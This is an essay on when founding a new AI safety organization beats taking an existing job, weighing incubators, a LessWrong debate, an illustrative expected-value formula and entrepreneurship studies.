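AI safety incubators have published much less about their results than AIM has. Catalyze Impact introduced the eleven organizations that took part in its London pilot in the winter of 2024–25, some of which had already received initial funding. This funding is an early sign of donor interest, but it is little evidence of whether the organizations will last or reduce any risk. For Halcyon Futures, the best available record is Kidd's list of organizations it helped launch, which includes Transluce, Goodfire, Lucid Computing and the AI Underwriting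 Company. No comparable figures seem to be public for Seldon Lab or for the incubator at Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley.

In any case, it is hard to assign credit for these organizations. The Safe AI Fund, a venture fund run by former Y Combinator president Geoff Ralston, has also invested in Lucid Computing, which verifies where AI computation takes place, and in the AI Underwriting Company, which develops insurance standards for AI agents. Ralston, who has a financial stake in safety being profitable, argues in *How profits can drive AI safety* that it must become profitable to spread. He concedes that purely commercial work is unlikely to solve some of the most serious dangers, including misaligned systems.

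New programmes keep appearing. On 2 December 2026, an organizer posting as keesbrinkmans described a two-week programme in San Francisco for people seeking co-founders for AI safety organizations. The team had designed it and filled 30 places in five days. The first two days brought five sign-ups, three of them spam, but emailing selected people worked much better. The programme has no results yet, but it will test whether incubation works without the months of research AIM does before each round.

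80,000 Hours has moved some way towards Kidd's position. It has had a career review on founding new projects since November 2021, though Kidd thought it felt like a stub. Its newer guide, *Building the field of AI safety*, calls field-building badly neglected, says that an hour of it can enable many hours of direct work, and lists entrepreneurial skills among the benefits. In 2026, 80,000 Hours also released a podcast interview with Max Nadeau of Coefficient Giving about recruiting founders for AI safety nonprofits. According to the episode summary, millions of dollars are available, and the hard part is finding founders who can explain convincingly how their work would reduce catastrophic risk. However, Nadeau is a grantmaker, and the founders and directors 80,000 Hours interviewed around the same time, such as Irving and Owain Evans, are researchers who run research organizations, the pattern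 Kidd had complained about.

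## When founding helps AI safety: the points in dispute

Kidd's post started a long argument on LessWrong. Several critics also wanted more good founders. Their disagreements with Kidd were mostly about who should start organizations, what they should build and how easily a new organization could do harm.

Count the value of a good existing job in AI safety as 1. Founding an organization is then worth

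p × V × (1 − r) − h × D

| Input | Meaning | Invented value | Dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the organization succeeds | 0.2 for an experienced founder, 0.05 for a novice | Experience, feedback |
| V | Value if it succeeds | 20 | Feedback, time |
| r | Chance that others would fill the gap anyway | 0.3 | Novelty |
| h | Chance that it does harm | 0.05 | Harm |
| D | Size of the harm | 10 | Harm |

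With these numbers, success is worth 14 after the discount for what others would have done, and the expected harm is 0.5. For the experienced founder, founding has an expected value of 0.2 × 14 − 0.5 = 2.3, more than twice the value of the job. For the novice, it is 0.2, so the novice should take the job. Founding breaks even with the job when p is about 0.11. Someone who would be exceptional in an existing job gives up more than 1 by founding, so they need a higher p.

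### How much experience a founder needs

A MATS mentor who commented on *AI safety undervalues founders* generally recommends founding only after some experience in the field. Like Karnofsky, the mentor stressed how little guidance founders get. The mentor also thought founders who judge badly will probably end up with a mediocre organization. The mentor was happy for outsiders to team up with people who know AI safety, but struggled to think of an organization that had gone well without at least one highly experienced and competent co-founder.

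Another reader asked about Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Someone named its chief operating officer, who joined shortly after it began, but someone else could find no evidence that the officer had AI safety experience. Nobody settled whether Apollo was an exception. A list of successes cannot show how much experience helps, because experienced people have presumably also founded many organizations that failed.

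Kidd replied that founding, like research, is best learned by doing. He pointed out that the commenter had published relatively few papers when MATS first approached them, and had since become one of the field's most effective mentors. That is a good argument for betting on promising people, though mentoring within an existing programme is much easier than starting one. Kidd agreed that strong researchers should found research organizations, but thought that people might learn field-building, advocacy or product development on the job. When another reader objected that field-builders also need to understand the field, he conceded that the best field-building organizations were started by people who had done such work before. *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, from BlueDot Stories, recounts that Kidd trained as a quantum physicist, but he too had earlier experience, through a university effective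 altruism group.

Research on ordinary companies offers some support to both sides. *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (Azoulay, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined US administrative data on firms, workers and owners. Founders of the fastest-growing one in a thousand new companies were 45 on average when they started, and the pattern was similar in high-technology sectors. Experience in the same industry predicted much higher rates of success. This finding is more useful here than the average age, which partly reflects who starts companies.

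*Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2010) examines whether having founded a company before helps founders succeed. It covers 8,753 founders of 3,796 companies that had raised venture capital by 2000, and counts a company as successful if it had gone public, or filed to, by the end of 2007. It adjusts for industry, year, location, stage of development and investors' experience. Founders who had succeeded before had a 30 percent chance of succeeding again, compared with 22 percent for those who had failed before and 21 percent for first-time founders.

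So having tried and failed seemed to add almost nothing to a founder's chance of success, which counts against the idea that people learn founding by doing it. When Gompers and colleagues compared whole companies instead of individual founders, the results fitted Kidd's view a little better. Companies with a founder who had failed before succeeded 21 percent of the time, and those with only first-time founders 17 percent. Investors' experience also mattered more for first-time founders, who succeeded 21 percent of the time with more experienced venture capital firms and 14 percent with less experienced ones. Founders with a past success did about equally well with either. The experienced firms may have given beginners better help or just picked better beginners, and the same uncertainty applies to incubators.

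These results apply only partly to AI safety. The study included only founders who had already persuaded an investor to back them, so it left out many of the weakest novices. It also defined success as going public, and a safety nonprofit has no similar event to show that its work was worth doing. The finding on industry experience probably transfers best, since a founder who knows the field is more likely to recognize which problems are real.

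In the invented example, the experienced founder is four times as likely to succeed as the novice. In the study, previously successful founders were less than 1.5 times as likely to succeed as first-time founders. If the ratio in AI safety were that small, the novice's p would be about 0.14 and founding would be worth about 1.4, which is more than the job is worth. The case against novices founding therefore depends on inexperience being a much bigger handicap in AI safety than in venture-backed companies. That seems plausible to me only for work that relies on research judgement. For a recruiting or events organization, the commercial figures may be a fair guide.

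Knowing the field is also different from knowing how to run an organization. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a 2026 conversation published by Austin Chen, Oliver Habryka of LessWrong said he was very confident that almost everyone around him was "just making it up" as a manager. He wanted access to the management knowledge Silicon Valley has built up over decades. He had also advised perhaps two dozen people against starting incubators, usually because they had never produced valuable work in the area. Few people have both kinds of experience, which is a good reason to have a cofounder. Kidd likewise suggested pairing people strong in operations with people strong technically.

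### Feedback from customers, funders and peers

A company that makes something nobody wants runs out of customers, but one of Kidd's critics argued that a safety nonprofit gets its feedback mainly from funders, AI labs and peers in the San Francisco Bay Area whose respect brings status. The labs employ much of the field's talent, so they influence what earns respect. An organization that wanted to grow very large also depended mostly on Open Philanthropy for funding, and the critic considered Open Philanthropy's outlook close to Anthropic's. An ambitious founder might therefore raise money, hire well and win admiration by doing whatever the labs and the main funder already favoured.

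The critic placed founders on a spectrum from people who want to mobilise large numbers of people to solve AI alignment to "reluctant founders", researchers who create a team because they see work that should be done and lack the capacity to do it themselves. The critic was most optimistic about people roughly 70 percent of the way towards the research end, because they mostly have some strategic judgement of their own. But the critic doubted that Kidd's proposals would attract them.

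Reluctant founders fit Karnofsky's conviction condition in an unusual way, because they have a strong vision for the work but no great desire to run an organization. Their vision should help them resist a funder's bad idea. But a researcher who resents hiring and managing people may build a team that falls apart when the researcher leaves.

Kidd agreed that people can easily overfit to the most prominent research agendas. MATS tries to prevent this by choosing some mentors to broaden the range of views, appointing people who disagree with each other to its selection committee, and requiring committee members to declare conflicts of interest. Kidd expected the problem to shrink as the field became larger and more varied.

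A dispute about MATS shows how hard it is to tell whether such an organization is improving. Kidd wrote that its bar had risen with every programme for four years. Its acceptance rate fell from 33 percent in summer 2022 to 4.3 percent in summer 2025, and he said mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores had all improved. Another critic thought it obvious that the typical participant had been getting worse, and claimed that half of the participants could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Someone who had attended both the fourth and the eighth programmes guessed that quality had declined slightly, but also remembered more very incompetent people in the fourth. They thought most participants in the eighth were very concerned about existential risk.

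The acceptance rate is weak evidence by itself, since it also falls when more unsuitable people apply. Kidd and the critic also wanted different things from participants, so better data on coding scores would not settle their disagreement. Kidd thought it good that participants now spent more time on experiments than on strategy documents, while the critic put little value on additional machine-learning skill.

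Charging for a service is one way to get clearer feedback. Chen prefers for-profit companies partly because they have to produce something that people will pay for, and he suggested that groups such as BlueDot, MATS and 80,000 Hours might charge employers for the people they place. Habryka replied that this would give 80,000 Hours a large conflict of interest, because the job with the most impact may not be the one whose employer pays most. Chen agreed that it would be bad to always send people to frontier labs. Revenue is good evidence that customers value a service, but they may value it for reasons other than reducing risk.

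In the example, poor feedback lowers p because founders take longer to correct their mistakes. It can also keep people from noticing that V is low. Suppose the experienced founder's organization is still as likely to meet its targets, but meeting them is worth only 5. Founding is then worth 0.2, no more than it was for the novice.

### Filling a gap or repeating existing work

Another commenter agreed that AI safety undervalues building things, but thought most of the benefit came from creating something new. Goodfire already does interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside AI models, and METR already tests them. The commenter saw value in new types of test, but not in a fifth testing company or a fourth interpretability lab. They worried that Kidd's advice to apply to incubators, circulate pitches and answer funders' calls would steer people towards already popular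 ideas, and was a poor way to find problems that are neglected because nobody has noticed them.

Kidd disagreed. By his count, only three or four decent-sized organizations were testing AI models for safety, which was few given how quickly the models change and how many dangers they might pose. New ones could specialize in biological risks, cyberattacks or manipulation, for example. He would not worry if the number of organizations like METR or Apollo doubled. He also thought that criticism of early pitches could reveal blind spots, and that many founders and funders already had lists of things they wanted someone to build.

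*There should be more AI safety orgs* makes a similar case on the grounds that many capable people were going unused because existing organizations did not grow fast enough to absorb them. Its author had recently started an AI safety organization and admitted to being biased. One of Kidd's critics, however, thought the largest employers, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, could take on a great many people, so anyone who only wanted to enlarge the field could work there. This critic also expected the results to be quite bad in many cases.

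Another commenter argued that founders look especially valuable in counterfactual terms, because an employee adds only the difference between them and the next-best hire, while without a founder the whole organization might not exist. This is true when nobody else would have started it. If somebody else would have done so six months later, the founder's contribution is closer to six months of the organization's work, plus or minus any difference in quality. The staff would often have done something useful elsewhere, which also reduces the founder's contribution.

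The example is quite sensitive to r. If r rises from 0.3 to 0.7, founding is worth only 0.7 to the experienced founder, so they should take the job. The two options are equal when r is about 0.63.

A second organization in an area can still have a low r. If METR has more work than it can do and cannot hire fast enough, another testing group may add nearly as much as the first. A prospective founder could check this by asking the existing organizations what work they are turning down, and whether one more good employee would let them do it. If so, joining them is probably better. Public lists of wanted projects, such as Coefficient Giving's, should raise r somewhat because many people read them, but Coefficient Giving had previously struggled to get promising applications.

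### The risk of doing harm

An AI safety startup can succeed commercially and still increase the risks from AI. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, a critic predicted that encouraging young people to start safety organizations would, by default, produce companies that sell "vaguely safety-adjacent" training environments to big labs. Models learn by trial and error on the simulated tasks in these environments, so better environments can make models more capable. The critic guessed that such companies make things worse, but was not confident.

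Kidd replied that he knew of only two such companies to come out of AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organizations that promote safety. He was sure there were other startups that detract from safety. The critic answered that selling training environments had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such companies would appear within one or two years.

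Taken at face value, two harmful organizations out of roughly 150 would put h at a little over 0.01, below the 0.05 in the example. But the count covers only one type of harmful company and does not measure how much harm each one does. With h that low, D would have to be nearly 140 for the experienced founder to do better by taking the job. A small data company is unlikely to do anywhere near that much harm, but a frontier AI company might, and the critic considered the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and arguably DeepMind to be the central examples of AI safety founders. Kidd's central examples were groups such as Redwood Research, METR and MATS. Much of their disagreement about harm comes from this choice of examples, because the harm from one company that greatly sped up AI could outweigh the good done by many useful nonprofits.

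Kidd also thought it relatively hard for a startup to do significant harm when so much of the economy is already pushing AI forward, though he made exceptions for a new frontier company or a toxic advocacy group. This applies the counterfactual discount to harm as well as benefit. A company that sells training data to a lab changes little if three rivals would have sold it the same data. The formula leaves that discount out, so it may overstate the harm from companies in crowded markets.

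One commenter thought selling training environments was good overall, not harmful, though worse than most technical safety work for people who know the field very well. Training models to lie less and break fewer security rules might leave more time to catch serious misalignment and let researchers use mostly reliable AI systems for safety work. If this is right, the formula should count the same company as helping safety rather than harming it.

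Field-building can go wrong too. One commenter helped recruit for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at workshops between 2018 and 2020, hoping for the kind of multiplier effects that Kidd describes. The most obvious effect was on a participant who began with little interest in AI safety and ended up wanting to work on it. A few months later, that participant left a job outside machine learning to help make AI more capable at OpenAI. The commenter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm, but pointed out that an organizer who changes someone's career after a short conversation knows very little about what that person will do next.

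Another commenter concluded that AI safety founders should be averse to risk. A venture investor can lose only the money invested, so it makes sense to back many long shots in the hope of a few enormous successes. When the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit, backing more long shots does not reliably produce a net benefit. This applies most to projects that could speed up AI or turn the public against safety work. Founders have much less reason to be cautious if their worst realistic outcome is a useless report.

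Habryka expected some founders from Chen's incubator to make the world worse, and thought they would then have reason to resist any open discussion of who had done harm. That resistance would hurt the whole field, and individual founders would not count this harm in their own calculations.

### Short timelines and faster founding

If very powerful AI arrives within a few years, the main difficulty for founders is how long a new organization takes to become useful. One that becomes useful in its third year has much less time to help if the most important decisions come in its fourth. The long wait that Karnofsky describes before a founder can leave is a smaller problem, since a founder doing valuable work may have no reason to go.

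With short timelines, a one-year delay can decide whether founding is worth more than the job. Suppose the value of 20 from success arrives evenly over years three to ten, and the value of the job arrives evenly over all ten years. If only the first four years count, success is worth 5 and the job 0.4. Assuming any harm comes early and is unchanged, founding is then worth 0.2 for the experienced founder, half as much as the job. If the organization could become useful one year sooner, success would be worth 7.5 and founding about 0.55, again more than the job.

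Short timelines also make it harder to follow the advice to get experience first. A novice who spends three years in the field may become a much better founder but have little time left to use what they learned. Trying again after a failure is also slow. The repeat founders that Gompers and colleagues studied started their second company more than five years after their first, on average. Someone who expects powerful AI soon may get only one serious attempt, which makes joining an experienced co-founder now more attractive than gaining experience first.

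Some parts of founding have become faster. Funders can approve large grants quickly, and AI can now write much of the software a new organization needs. Chen started his incubator, Surplus, partly because people who run into a problem can now often build a solution themselves instead of first finding an engineer. He planned a programme of about three months for 10 to 20 founders, with roughly $100,000 for each. He wondered whether writers with good ideas might now make good founders.

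Habryka was doubtful because he thought founders would still have to talk to users, keep improving the product and do a lot of tedious work. AI agents may save months in building a software tool. They probably save less time for an organization that has to persuade an AI company to grant access to its models, or a government to trust its findings, because other people cause most of those delays.

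Faster building also raises r. If one person can make a useful tool in a week, so can many others, so having the idea gives a founder less of a lead. Some of these projects may not need an organization, since a researcher can build a tool with AI agents over a few weekends and release it without leaving their job.
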